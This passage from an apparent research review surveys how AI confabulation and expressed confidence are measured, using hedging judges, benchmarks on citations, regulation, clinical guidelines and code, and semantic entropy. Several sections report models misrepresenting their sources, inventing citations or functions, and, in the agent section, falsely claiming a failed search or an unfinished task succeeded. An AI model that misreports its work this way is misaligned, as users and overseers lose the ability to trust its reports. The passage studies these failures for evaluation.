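"It was probably Edward Lyle" should therefore score about 0.69.

To check the judge, researchers add survey phrases to short factual answers and compare its scores with the survey's averages. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 answers, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.884, where 1 is a perfect linear match. *MetaFaith* had reached 0.665 with an older Gemini model, and 0.210 with a prompt from earlier work. The number of texts rated at once can matter as much as the prompt. A smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 0.436 rating one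 text at a time and 0.827 rating twenty together.

The correlation of 0.884 somewhat overstates how well the judge performs, because every test answer contained a phrase from the survey and the judge's prompt included several of the survey's values. On 759 longer texts that people had rated directly, the correlation was 0.629. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate scores. On the short answers, the mean squared error was 0.0189, or a typical error of about 0.14, which is slightly more than the gap between "likely" and "better than even".

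Some of the examples in the prompt are questionable too. One sentence says that certain evolutionary losses are "likely" to matter and is rated 0.267, far below the survey's 0.71 for the same word. Another, rated 0.129, says there is little chance that anyone other than a named writer directed a film. That rating suits the phrase "little chance", but most readers would conclude that the writer almost certainly directed the film. A judge that followed this example would treat "There's little chance that anyone but Edward Lyle designed the library" as very hesitant.

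Abstentions need to be handled separately because the prompt gives "not enough information" the maximum score of 1. Suppose a model abstains on five of ten library questions and writes "probably" on the other five. Its average decisiveness is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.69) / 10, or about 0.85. A model that answers all ten, calling each architect "highly likely", averages 0.87. The scores are almost the same, though the first model left half the questions unanswered. *MetaFaith* can avoid this problem because its first step finds no claim in an abstention. Gani and colleagues rate whole steps of a model's written reasoning without splitting them into claims, so their method doesn't exclude abstentions this way.

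People rate abstentions well below the top of the scale. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five raters gave a sentence beginning "I cannot confirm" between 25 and 45 out of 100, a bare claim about where two people first met between 70 and 85, and a claim beginning "I'm positive" between 85 and 95. These few sample sentences suggest that readers keep some doubt about an unhedged claim. The judge prompt rates "The answer is 100" at 1, which leaves no room for that doubt.

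### Phrases as a range of readings

People also disagree with each other about what a phrase means. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent a statement's wording as a distribution of readings instead of a single score. They use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is the average reading, and its concentration measures how closely readers agree:

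$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha+\beta.$$

If the readings have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the matching concentration is

$$\kappa = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1.$$

The five raters mentioned above scored "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" as 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65. The mean is 0.55, the variance is 0.00625 and the concentration is about 39. Suppose five people scored "Local tradition credits Edward Lyle" as 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. The mean is again 0.55, but the concentration is only about 5. A single score of 0.55 doesn't show that one reader would look the architect up and another would accept the name without checking.

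Collecting many human readings is expensive, so Yeh and colleagues have three language models each rate a statement three times instead. They validated these ratings against human ones, but models trained on similar text could still agree with each other more than people do.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked human raters for the lowest and highest plausible values of each phrase. These ranges capture vagueness in one person's reading as well as disagreement between people. For English phrases, the average range was 0.39 to 0.61. The true spread may be wider, because they removed anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40% or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. This filter removes careless raters, but also people who really read the phrases that way.

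A simple lookup method using these ratings was surprisingly accurate. It found the rated expressions most similar to a new one and averaged their values, and its estimates of the mean rating were off by 0.075 on average. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the same task, was off by 0.183. A list of phrases can evidently be useful if it comes with human ratings and doesn't require exact matches.

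### Hedges, abstentions and numerical scores

A model can express the same doubt as a hedge, an abstention or a number, and the choice affects how overconfident it looks. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested all three with short logic stories. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, nobody can tell from the story whether it is in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the answer is yes.

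One study ran three tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 300 uncertain stories and 150 certain ones. In the hedging test, a judge model decided whether wording such as "is" or "might be" expressed certainty. In the abstention test, any answer with "I don't know" counted as uncertain. In the numerical test, the model gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as certain. On the uncertain stories, Qwen was wrongly certain in 14% of cases in the hedging test, 27% in the abstention test and 80% in the numerical test.

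Part of the difference comes from the prompts. The hedging prompt started the model's reply with the hidden object, as in "The stamp", which leads naturally to "is" or "might be". The abstention prompt supplied the words "I don't know". The numerical prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer without first asking for an answer, and a 5 could reflect confidence that the story didn't settle the question.

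A further experiment makes it unlikely that prompts explain all the results. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that push it towards words like "might". Tripling their strength turned 30 of 82 wrongly definite answers in the abstention test into "I don't know", but changed only one of 241 wrong scores in the numerical test. In this model, hedging and abstaining seem to share some features that barely affect its confidence scores. The study covers one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, so the proportions won't carry over to others, but it shows that testing confidence scores is a poor substitute for reading the model's prose.

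### Whether a phrase predicts accuracy

A phrase could still be informative if a model used it consistently, even in a way that people found odd. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often a model was right when it used each phrase, rather than how readers interpreted the phrase. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 80 are correct, the phrase has an accuracy of 80% for that model on those questions.

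One study tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. The prompt asked for exactly one phrase expressing confidence or doubt per answer, so the results concern hedging on request. When the study used the accuracy of answers containing each phrase to predict results on new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.17 percentage points. On a different dataset it was 17.73 points, slightly worse than the 16.60 points for confidence percentages that the models stated directly.

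The order of the phrases also changed between datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. For example, "fairly certain" might go with more correct answers than "probably" in medicine but fewer in law. Chance explains some of this, since the main analysis included phrases that appeared only ten times. But the correlation was still 0.21 when Liu, Zong and colleagues required at least 100 appearances, so rare phrases aren't the main cause.

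Much of the shift follows the difficulty of the questions. A phrase's accuracy tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. Models kept using the same phrases on harder material even though they were wrong more often. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a cross-dataset error of 10.40 points, compared with 24.81 for the worst, Mistral 7B. Phrase accuracy generally varied less across datasets for stronger models, and it may vary even less for current ones. Neither test measures whether a phrase matches the model's own certainty on a particular question.

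### Markers in other languages

The values in an English phrase list don't carry over to its translations. Terranova and colleagues collected native speakers' ratings of 80 expressions each in English, French, German, Chinese, Italian, Japanese and Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain expressions higher values than the other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain expressions lower values. Scoring a Japanese answer with English values could therefore overstate how decisive it sounds to a Japanese reader.

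It isn't clear how much of the difference between languages comes from the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions for each language, and the Italian ones may have been stronger. Only seven Hindi raters remained after the attention checks, and native speakers didn't validate the wording in every language beforehand. The models' confidence was also best calibrated in English, though the difference from French wasn't significant. For a multilingual test, it is safest to have native speakers rate actual answers in each language.

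### A code for each claim

Researchers can combine these methods by coding the claim that the evidence doesn't support, which in the library example is the architect's name. Four codes cover most answers.

| Code | Rule | Library answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The answer names no architect and admits that the information is missing | "The note doesn't say, and I don't know." |
| Hedge on the missing point | The answer names an architect and attaches doubt to that claim | "It was probably Edward Lyle." |
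| General disclaimer only | The answer names an architect, and the only doubt is a warning about the answer as a whole | "I can make mistakes, so check important details. Edward Lyle designed it." |
| Bare claim | The answer names an architect, and no doubt applies to the claim | "Edward Lyle designed it, and it is perhaps his finest work." |

The coder first checks whether the answer names an architect, then looks for expressions of doubt. An answer that discusses the slate roof instead of the architect fits none of the codes. It isn't an abstention, because it contains no statement that information is missing, so evasions need a separate count.

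"The note doesn't say, but Edward Lyle designed the building" is a bare claim. The opening rules out the note as the source of the name, and most people would assume the model knew it from somewhere else. "I don't know, but it was Edward Lyle" contradicts itself, but the doubt concerns the architect, so it counts as a hedge on the missing point. In a Classical Chinese text, opening with "I don't know" might be pure courtesy, and a coder who knew the convention would choose "bare claim".

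Giving the whole answer a single code can hide an invented claim. For example, an answer might read, "The note doesn't say who designed it. Edward Lyle was the town's leading architect at the time." The first sentence is an abstention about the designer, but the second is an unhedged claim about Lyle's standing in the town, and a reader will probably infer that Lyle was the designer.

The code also doesn't record how strong a hedge is. "Almost certainly Edward Lyle" and "possibly Edward Lyle" get the same code, although the first may leave a reader as confident as a bare claim would. A decisiveness score recorded beside the code keeps the difference. Keeping the exact wording also helps. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with 404 participants, in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less inclined to agree with an AI system. The impersonal "It's not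 clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

None of the codes depends on whether the claim is supported. "The library opened in 1907" is also a bare claim, but it is justified because the note gives the year.

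## What counts as confabulation in different kinds of task

A claim stated without qualification is a confabulation only if it lacks adequate support, and researchers test for that in different ways. Some count any false claim. Others count a claim if the supplied material doesn't support it, or if the model gives a different answer when asked again. Still others count only false claims stated without qualification.

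The same answer can get different labels under these criteria. Suppose Walter Finch designed the library, though the note doesn't mention him. Suppose also that an old newspaper wrongly credited Samuel Orme and many websites copied the mistake. The table labels five answers from models that learned different things in training.

| Answer | Where the name came from | False | Unsupported by the note | Changes when asked again | False and unqualified |
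|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Walter Finch designed it." | A lucky guess | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Edward Lyle designed it." | A wrong guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It was probably Edward Lyle." | A wrong guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Walter Finch designed it." | A town history in the training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Samuel Orme designed it." | The websites that copied the mistake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

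Each of the four criteria classifies the answers differently, and the flat claim about Edward Lyle is the only answer that counts as confabulation under all four. The two answers naming Finch are worded identically, but only the one that was a guess changes when the question is asked again.

Counting only false claims as confabulation misses confident guesses that happen to be right. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported finding a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was actually unsure of. Checking claims only against the note has the opposite problem, because it wrongly counts facts that the model had learned in training but that the note doesn't contain.

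In this table, repeating the questions identifies exactly the three guesses, but that is partly luck. A model with no information about the library might name Edward Lyle every time because the name sounds right for an English architect of 1907. Repeated questioning can give useful evidence of guessing, but it can't define confabulation by itself.

Yona and colleagues prefer the criterion of false and unqualified claims, which counts the answer about Orme. They call errors like this one, which a model makes with real confidence, "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can fix them. The wrong guess about Lyle is different because the model could have expressed its doubt. A rate based on this criterion combines both kinds of error, so a developer can't tell from the rate alone whether the model needs better knowledge or needs to express doubt when it has it.

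### Ground truth and the unit of labelling

Whatever the criterion, a labeller needs a ground truth to check the answer against and has to decide how much text each label covers, both of which vary with the task.

| Task | Usual ground truth | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | A reference answer | The whole answer |
| Answer from documents | The supplied text | The answer or each claim |
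| Legal or regulatory question | The official text in force at the time | The answer, with the provision it relies on |
| Long answer | A database or reference work | Each claim |
| Conversation with citations | The cited sources | Each claim, with its citation |
| Clinical answer with quotations | The quoted passages | Each sentence that makes a claim |
| Code | Package registries and documentation | The whole response |
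| Agent work | The record of actions and results | Each action or report |

### Short factual questions

Short questions are the easiest to label, because a grader only has to compare the answer with a reference. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model had to answer without searching. Graders marked each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 6% higher. Both rates could rise because Opus 5 abstained less often.

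None of these three grades fits a hedged wrong answer such as "It was probably Edward Lyle." A grader has to treat it as an ordinary error, which ignores the hedge, or as an abstention, which ignores the wrong name. Answers that don't match the reference's precision are also hard to grade. If the reference is "Walter Finch", then "a local architect" may be true but doesn't answer the question, and "Finch & Sons" may or may not mean the same thing.

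A researcher can avoid the need for reference answers by asking about things that don't exist, since any specific answer must be invented. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared such questions with questions about real but obscure things. Its 350 short questions included some about made-up artworks and research papers, and some with the same wording about works by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the made-up items than on the obscure ones, where they invented more answers.

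Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess, while made-up ones leave none. If so, questions about made-up items are both the easiest to label and the easiest for a model to handle well. A test built only from imaginary libraries would probably overstate how careful models are about real ones.

### Answers from documents

When the user supplies a document, the ground truth depends on the request. If the user asks "According to the note, who designed the library?", the right answer is that the note doesn't name the architect. If the user attaches the note and asks only who designed the library, the model should name Walter Finch if it learned in training that he was the architect.

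Fan and colleagues argue that checking answers against supplied documents partly measures whether a model follows an instruction to use nothing else. That is a fair objection, but labellers can record the use of outside knowledge separately from false claims about the documents. A model that answers "The note doesn't name the architect, but I recall that it was Walter Finch" has used outside knowledge and been honest about it. If it answers "According to the note, Walter Finch designed the library", it has named the right architect but misreported the note's contents, so the stated source of a fact needs its own label.

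A model can score much higher on faithfulness to its input than on factual accuracy. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* scores the two separately, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in thinking mode got 100 for staying faithful to the input but 72 for avoiding factual errors. Its final score of 86 is the average, which hides the gap. The faithfulness category also covers formatting errors and missed instructions, so a model could lose points there without making anything up.

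### Regulations and the evidence behind them

In law and regulation, a document can be on the right subject and still lack the necessary provision. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, examined this problem in 192 questions in Mexican Spanish, nearly all about Mexican financial regulation. Retrieval software had supplied up to three passages for each question and treated 135 as covered because it had found similar enough text.

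Hu and colleagues had AI agents check whether the passages contained every fact needed for the reference answer. The passages contained all the facts for 98 of the 135 questions, some for 13 and none for 22. The other two questions were badly constructed. About a quarter of the "covered" questions therefore didn't have enough evidence.

This changes the labels a great deal. Two models had failed the same 16 questions, and the audit traced all 16 failures to the test. Thirteen questions lacked the necessary facts, two were badly constructed, and one had an outdated reference answer. On that last question, four models had given the current figure for a tax threshold and been marked wrong because the reference used an old one. For nine questions with no supporting evidence, at least one model answered correctly from memory, usually while saying that the fact came from outside the supplied text.

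On the 98 questions with complete evidence, each of eleven models answered at least 95 correctly. The auditing agents could see which answers had been marked wrong, which may have made them more likely to blame the evidence. No expert in the field checked the reference answers. But the agents had to quote the text that supported each fact, and a program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the text.

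Hu and colleagues then looked at how nine models responded to the 35 questions with partial or missing evidence when the prompt told them to always answer. They sorted 314 responses into four groups.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Claims that the supplied text supports an answer it doesn't contain | 38% |
| Gives a correct answer from memory | 29% |
| Gives a wrong answer from memory | 25% |
| Abstains | 9% |

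Only the first group counts as confabulation in this scheme. But the model might have mislearned a wrong answer labeled "from memory" or made it up on the spot, and the label doesn't distinguish the two. If all of those answers were made up, the confabulation share would be 63% instead of 38%. Even the 38% is rough, because a language model assigned the labels and no human checked them.

The distinction between a wrong answer and a wrong source matters especially in law. Hu and colleagues cite a Stanford assessment of commercial legal research tools that counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded". A model might give the right filing deadline but attribute it to an article about something else. A compliance officer who copied that reference into a filing would be citing the wrong source, even though the deadline was right. Thresholds may also change from year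 to year, so whether an answer is correct can depend on the date of the transaction.

### Long answers split into claims

A long answer can mix true, false and unsupported statements, so researchers usually split it into claims. The number of invented claims then depends on how much the model elaborates. "Edward Lyle designed the library" contains one invented claim. If the model adds that Lyle trained in Leeds and died in 1921, the answer contains three, although all of them follow from inventing Lyle as the architect.

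Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, avoid this problem by choosing the claims in advance. Their software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specified details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children.

The software first looks for abstentions. It then compares each remaining answer with a description of the subject, using similarity of meaning and shared words, and rejects the answer if it seems to be about something else. If the answer passes, the software checks the three details against Wikidata.

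Robertson and colleagues ran this test on 25 models, all now at least a year old, ten times each with 150 questions. Excluding abstentions, 8.2% of GPT-5's answers failed the comparison with the description, and 23.9% of the details in the answers that passed were wrong or missing. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 43.6% and 52.5%. The larger models usually identified the subject correctly but were less reliable on the details.

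However, "wrong or missing" covers more than invention. An answer that gives Williams's occupation and birthplace but omits his children fails on one detail without inventing anything. An answer with "I don't know" in place of the children's names would probably fail in the same way, because the software checks for abstention in the answer as a whole. The model could also make up an award elsewhere in the 200 words, and the check wouldn't detect it. The 23.9% therefore includes omissions and excludes some inventions.

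The scoring also gives an abstention one point out of three, the same as an answer with one correct detail and two invented ones. That may be a reasonable compromise for someone measuring knowledge, but the two answers are very different to someone measuring confabulation.

### Conversations with citations

Because no database covers everything people ask about, the main part of *HalluHard* asks models to cite a source for each factual claim and checks the claim against that source. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers.

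For everything except programming, a judge model extracts the claims and checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For example, a model cited a paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and claimed that the set covered time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

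Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each answer. Two of the strongest models available in late 2025 had these failure rates on the research questions.

| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source doesn't support the claim | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
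| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

With web search, the models rarely cited a nonexistent paper, but they often cited a real one that didn't support what they had written. One reason is that many papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They may have relied on an abstract or on another source's description of the paper.

These rates overstate confabulation. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as an output that neither the supplied documents nor the model's own knowledge supports, but their test requires support from the cited source. If a model correctly states from its own knowledge that Walter Finch designed the library but cites a newspaper article that doesn't mention him, the test fails the whole claim, even though only the citation is wrong.

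Fan and colleagues rely on citations because outsiders can't inspect what most models learned in training. A citation that checks out is good evidence that a claim has a real source. Failing to find a cited source is weaker evidence that the model made it up, especially if the material is obscure. They treat any source the judge can't find as a hallucinated reference. That is usually safe for an article in a major journal, but a real pamphlet from a town's historical society might exist only on paper.

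Evaluating conversations also requires deciding how to count repeated mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers came up again later, and failure rates on the questions that required citations rose as conversations went on. If a model invents Edward Lyle in its first answer and repeats his name in the next two, counting by answer gives three confabulations, while counting by invention gives one. Both methods are defensible. The first measures how often a reader meets an invented claim, and the second measures how often the model comes up with a new one.

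If the user then asks what else Lyle built, the labeller should ignore the model's earlier answer when looking for evidence. Otherwise, one claim the model made up could count as evidence for another.

### Clinical claims and quotations

A doctor with little time can check a quotation more easily than a citation to a whole paper. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same relevant guideline sections and had to attach an exact quotation to each clinical claim.

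The unit of evaluation is a sentence that makes at least one checkable claim. A sentence counts as fully supported only if it has a quotation, the quotation appears in the cited section, and the quotation supports every part of the sentence.

Claude Opus 5 provided a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its 658 claim sentences, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Long sentences need more support, and Opus 5 wrote more of them than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

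Most of the shortfall came from extra details. In one case Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but said nothing about the twelfth week. Zhang and colleagues also looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

- The claim makes a recommendation stronger, for instance by turning "should" into "must".
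- The claim extends advice for one group, such as people with diabetes, to everyone.
- The claim turns an association into a cause.

Opus 5 had been given evidence for most of the other 62.9% of its claims but quoted too little of it, so it would be wrong to count the whole group as confabulations. When another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had been given, it found full support for 316 more claims, which raised the supported share to 85.1%.

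The last 14.9% isn't a confabulation rate either. It includes claims without a usable quotation and claims that exaggerated a recommendation, and the search for further evidence covered only claims with unsupported additions. Some of the rest may be inventions, but the study doesn't separate them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully supported claim may still be medically wrong, because a guideline may be out of date. A claim may also be correct without a quotation that proves it. The researchers based every question on the guidelines, so the study tests how well models present evidence they have, not what they would do if the guidelines didn't contain the answer.

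### Code and agent work

Some confabulations in code are easy to define because a package or function either exists or doesn't. Fan and colleagues check for three kinds of error in the programming part of *HalluHard*: installation commands for nonexistent packages, faulty imports, and calls to functions or options that don't exist. One of their examples is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which looks like a function in the pandas data library but isn't one.

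The label applies to the whole response, not to each function call. The judge has to see all the code because a function it can't find online may be one the model defined a few lines earlier. But a single invented call makes the whole response fail, so longer responses are more likely to fail. If each call had an independent 2% chance of being invented, a response with one call would fail 2% of the time and a response with 20 calls would fail about 33% of the time.

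Without web search, Opus 4.5 failed on 25.7% of programming responses and 84.0% of research claims. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first counts responses and the second counts claims with their citations. In programming tasks, whether a package exists can also depend on when the labeller checks. Someone could later publish a package under a name that a model invented, so the labeller needs to know which version of the registry to use.

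An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, also makes claims about what it has done. Suppose we ask one to search the town archive for the name of the library's architect, and the search fails with an error. If the agent reports "The archive lists Edward Lyle", we can tell from the search log that it made this up, even if we don't know who designed the library. If it reports "I searched the archive and found no architect", it names nobody but still misreports a failed search as one that ran and found nothing.

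Anthropic categorizes input hallucinations and false completion claims separately. Input hallucination includes inventing a missing file, tool output or earlier message, or materially misrepresenting a real one. A false completion claim is a statement that a task is finished, successful or verified when it isn't. False completion claims can be harder to label. An agent that writes "All tests pass" may be reporting the results accurately even though the tests don't cover the broken part.

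A model can also act on a guess without stating it. Anthropic tested this with a software tool that the model hadn't seen in training. In the scenario, a teammate supplies a command that wouldn't have worked and asks for a similar one. The model should read the documentation before running anything that could change the system. Claude Opus 5 scored near the top of a five-point scale, higher than all earlier Claude models.

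The failure here is deciding to run a command without checking it. A guess that happens to work still shows a lack of care, much like naming the right architect by luck. A command can't include a hedge such as "probably", so a model has to show its uncertainty by checking the syntax or asking first. Anthropic classes this test under overconfidence. The score measures caution on a scale, so it can't be compared with a percentage of invented claims. Opus 5 already scores almost the maximum, so the test can show little further improvement.

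### Inference, summaries and invention on request

Some content is acceptable even though it is absent from the source. The library note gives the opening year as 1907, so a model can say that the library opened before the First World War. The note doesn't mention the war, but the conclusion follows from the opening year and the fact that the war began in 1914, which almost any reader would accept.

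By contrast, "Thomas Hale chose the architect" is only likely, because people who pay for buildings often choose the architect, but Hale might have left it to the town council. "Hale may have chosen the architect himself" is reasonable speculation if the user has asked for ideas. A workable rule is to accept a conclusion if it follows from the source and common knowledge, and to expect a hedge if it is only likely. Labellers will still disagree about what counts as common knowledge, particularly in medicine and law, where an inference that is obvious to a specialist may seem unsupported to anyone else.

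A summary has to leave things out and often uses more general words. Hale was a brewer, so "A local businessman paid for the library" is a fair summary, but "Local businessmen paid for the library" invents at least one more donor. A careless summary can broaden a narrow statement without adding names or numbers, so it is useful to check for the three kinds of exaggeration that Zhang and colleagues looked for.

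Models are sometimes asked to summarise information that isn't there. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to summarise what a set of documents said about a topic that none of the documents covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44% of the time. Both models are old, but the situation is common. A user who asks for a summary of "what the note says about the architect" assumes that the note mentions the architect. If it doesn't, the only accurate response is to say so.

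If the user asks for a short story about the library's architect, an invented name like Edward Lyle is welcome. Yona and colleagues exclude creative tasks from their argument because readers of fiction want made-up content. They also answer the objection that users dislike constant hedging, arguing that a model can express doubt about one date or one line of code without hedging the rest of the text.

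Permission to invent doesn't always cover everything in a piece of writing. A user who asks for the text of a plaque wants good prose, but also expects the facts on it to be true. If a user reads the story about Lyle and then asks who really designed the library, the model can't use the story as evidence. A labeller needs to see the request as well as the answer, because the same sentence can be fiction in response to one request and a confabulation in response to another.

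### One definition or several

The main argument against defining confabulation separately for each kind of task is that nobody could compare the results. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues consider inconsistent definitions and categories a major obstacle to measuring hallucination. For example, The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate OpenAI measured for its GPT-6 Astra model had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, while Opus 4.5 with web search averaged 30.2% on *HalluHard*. Some of the difference between the two models' rates may come from the models themselves, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

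A shared definition would also make it harder for a developer to pick whichever meaning gives the lowest confabulation rate. The failure is much the same across tasks, since a made-up architect, an invented filing deadline and a nonexistent function all give the reader something specific to rely on without adequate grounds.

Confabulation figures may not be comparable across tasks even when they use the same definition. Fan and colleagues apply one definition to law, research, medicine and programming, but have to count claims in some of these areas and whole responses in another. The support required also differs by field. In medicine, a quotation has to support every detail of a recommendation, while a historian may accept a reliable book.

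Another argument for task-specific labels is that they can point to the remedy. Opus 5 needs to quote more of the guideline in many of its clinical answers. A model that attributes a deadline to the wrong regulation needs to check its source, and an agent that guesses a command needs to read the manual. If we labelled all three "confabulation", we would lose information that could help fix them. But as specialised labels spread, "hallucination" can come to include formatting errors, as it does in the HKU report.

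It is better to keep one definition of confabulation and vary the test for adequate support with the task. Labellers can record separately whether a claim is true, whether the supplied material supports it, whether the model had learned it, and whether the wording expressed doubt. They would record the flat claim about Edward Lyle as false, unsupported, not learned and unhedged. If they also recorded whether the answer changed when the question was repeated, other researchers could apply any of the four criteria without relabelling the answers.

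Filling in several entries for each claim takes more work than assigning a single label, and checking claims is already slow. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten *HalluHard* answers, because they had to understand the cited papers first. Annotators sometimes won't be able to fill in every entry, especially the one for what the model knew. Leaving that entry blank is better than inferring it from whether the answer was right.

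## Comparing an answer's wording with the model's own uncertainty

Researchers can rarely inspect directly what a model has learned about a library's architect, but they can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same name. A model that names Edward Lyle in six answers out of ten is uncertain about the architect, however firm any one of those answers sounds. Agreement across answers is the usual estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence, or its own certainty about a claim. Comparing this estimate with an answer's wording shows whether the answer conveys the model's uncertainty.

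### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

Models choose each piece of text partly at random, so one question can produce several answers. In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used this variation to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random number that starts the sampling. In their example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D.

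Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times with random sampling switched on.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Lyle" and "The architect was Edward Lyle" form one group.
3. A formula turns the groups into a single score, the semantic entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, then

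$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

This version only counts answers. The main version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, which outsiders often can't see, but the two perform about equally well.

Suppose ten answers to the library question name Lyle six times, Samuel Orme three times and Walter Finch once. Then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

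Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different names would score about 2.30.

To judge the wording of a particular answer, we need the agreement figure for the name in that answer. Entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is 0.90 whichever name the model gives, even though the model's confidence is 0.6 in Lyle, 0.3 in Orme and 0.1 in Finch.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the model's true rate of naming Lyle is 60%, about a third of sets of ten will name him at most four times or at least eight. The measure also needs a rule for abstentions. Suppose six answers name Lyle and four say "I don't know." If only contradictions lower confidence, confidence in Lyle is 1, because an abstention doesn't contradict him. If abstentions count as a separate group, agreement is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. Abstentions are common when evidence is thin, so this choice can change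 the results a lot.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, withholding the passages that contained the answers. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning reached only 0.691, because it rises when the same answer is phrased differently. The software can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put these in different groups and flagged a confabulation.

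Longer answers need an extra step, since a model may write about someone's family in one sample and career in the next without being unsure of either. The researchers extracted 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. If an answer about the library said that Lyle trained in Leeds, the question would be "Where did Lyle train?"

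### What repeated answers miss

Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. If the model has learned to wrongly credit Samuel Orme, all ten answers may name him, which would make the entropy 0. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Some later work keeps the narrow use of "confabulation". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. But a model that lacks knowledge can still be consistent, since it may answer "Lyle" every time just because the name sounds right.

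*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that followed semantic entropy. Many keep the repeated sampling but change how they compare the answers. Some score how strongly one answer implies another, instead of deciding whether the two belong in the same group. This could help with the two launch dates. Other methods correct the entropy estimate, which is usually too low because a small sample won't include every name the model might give.

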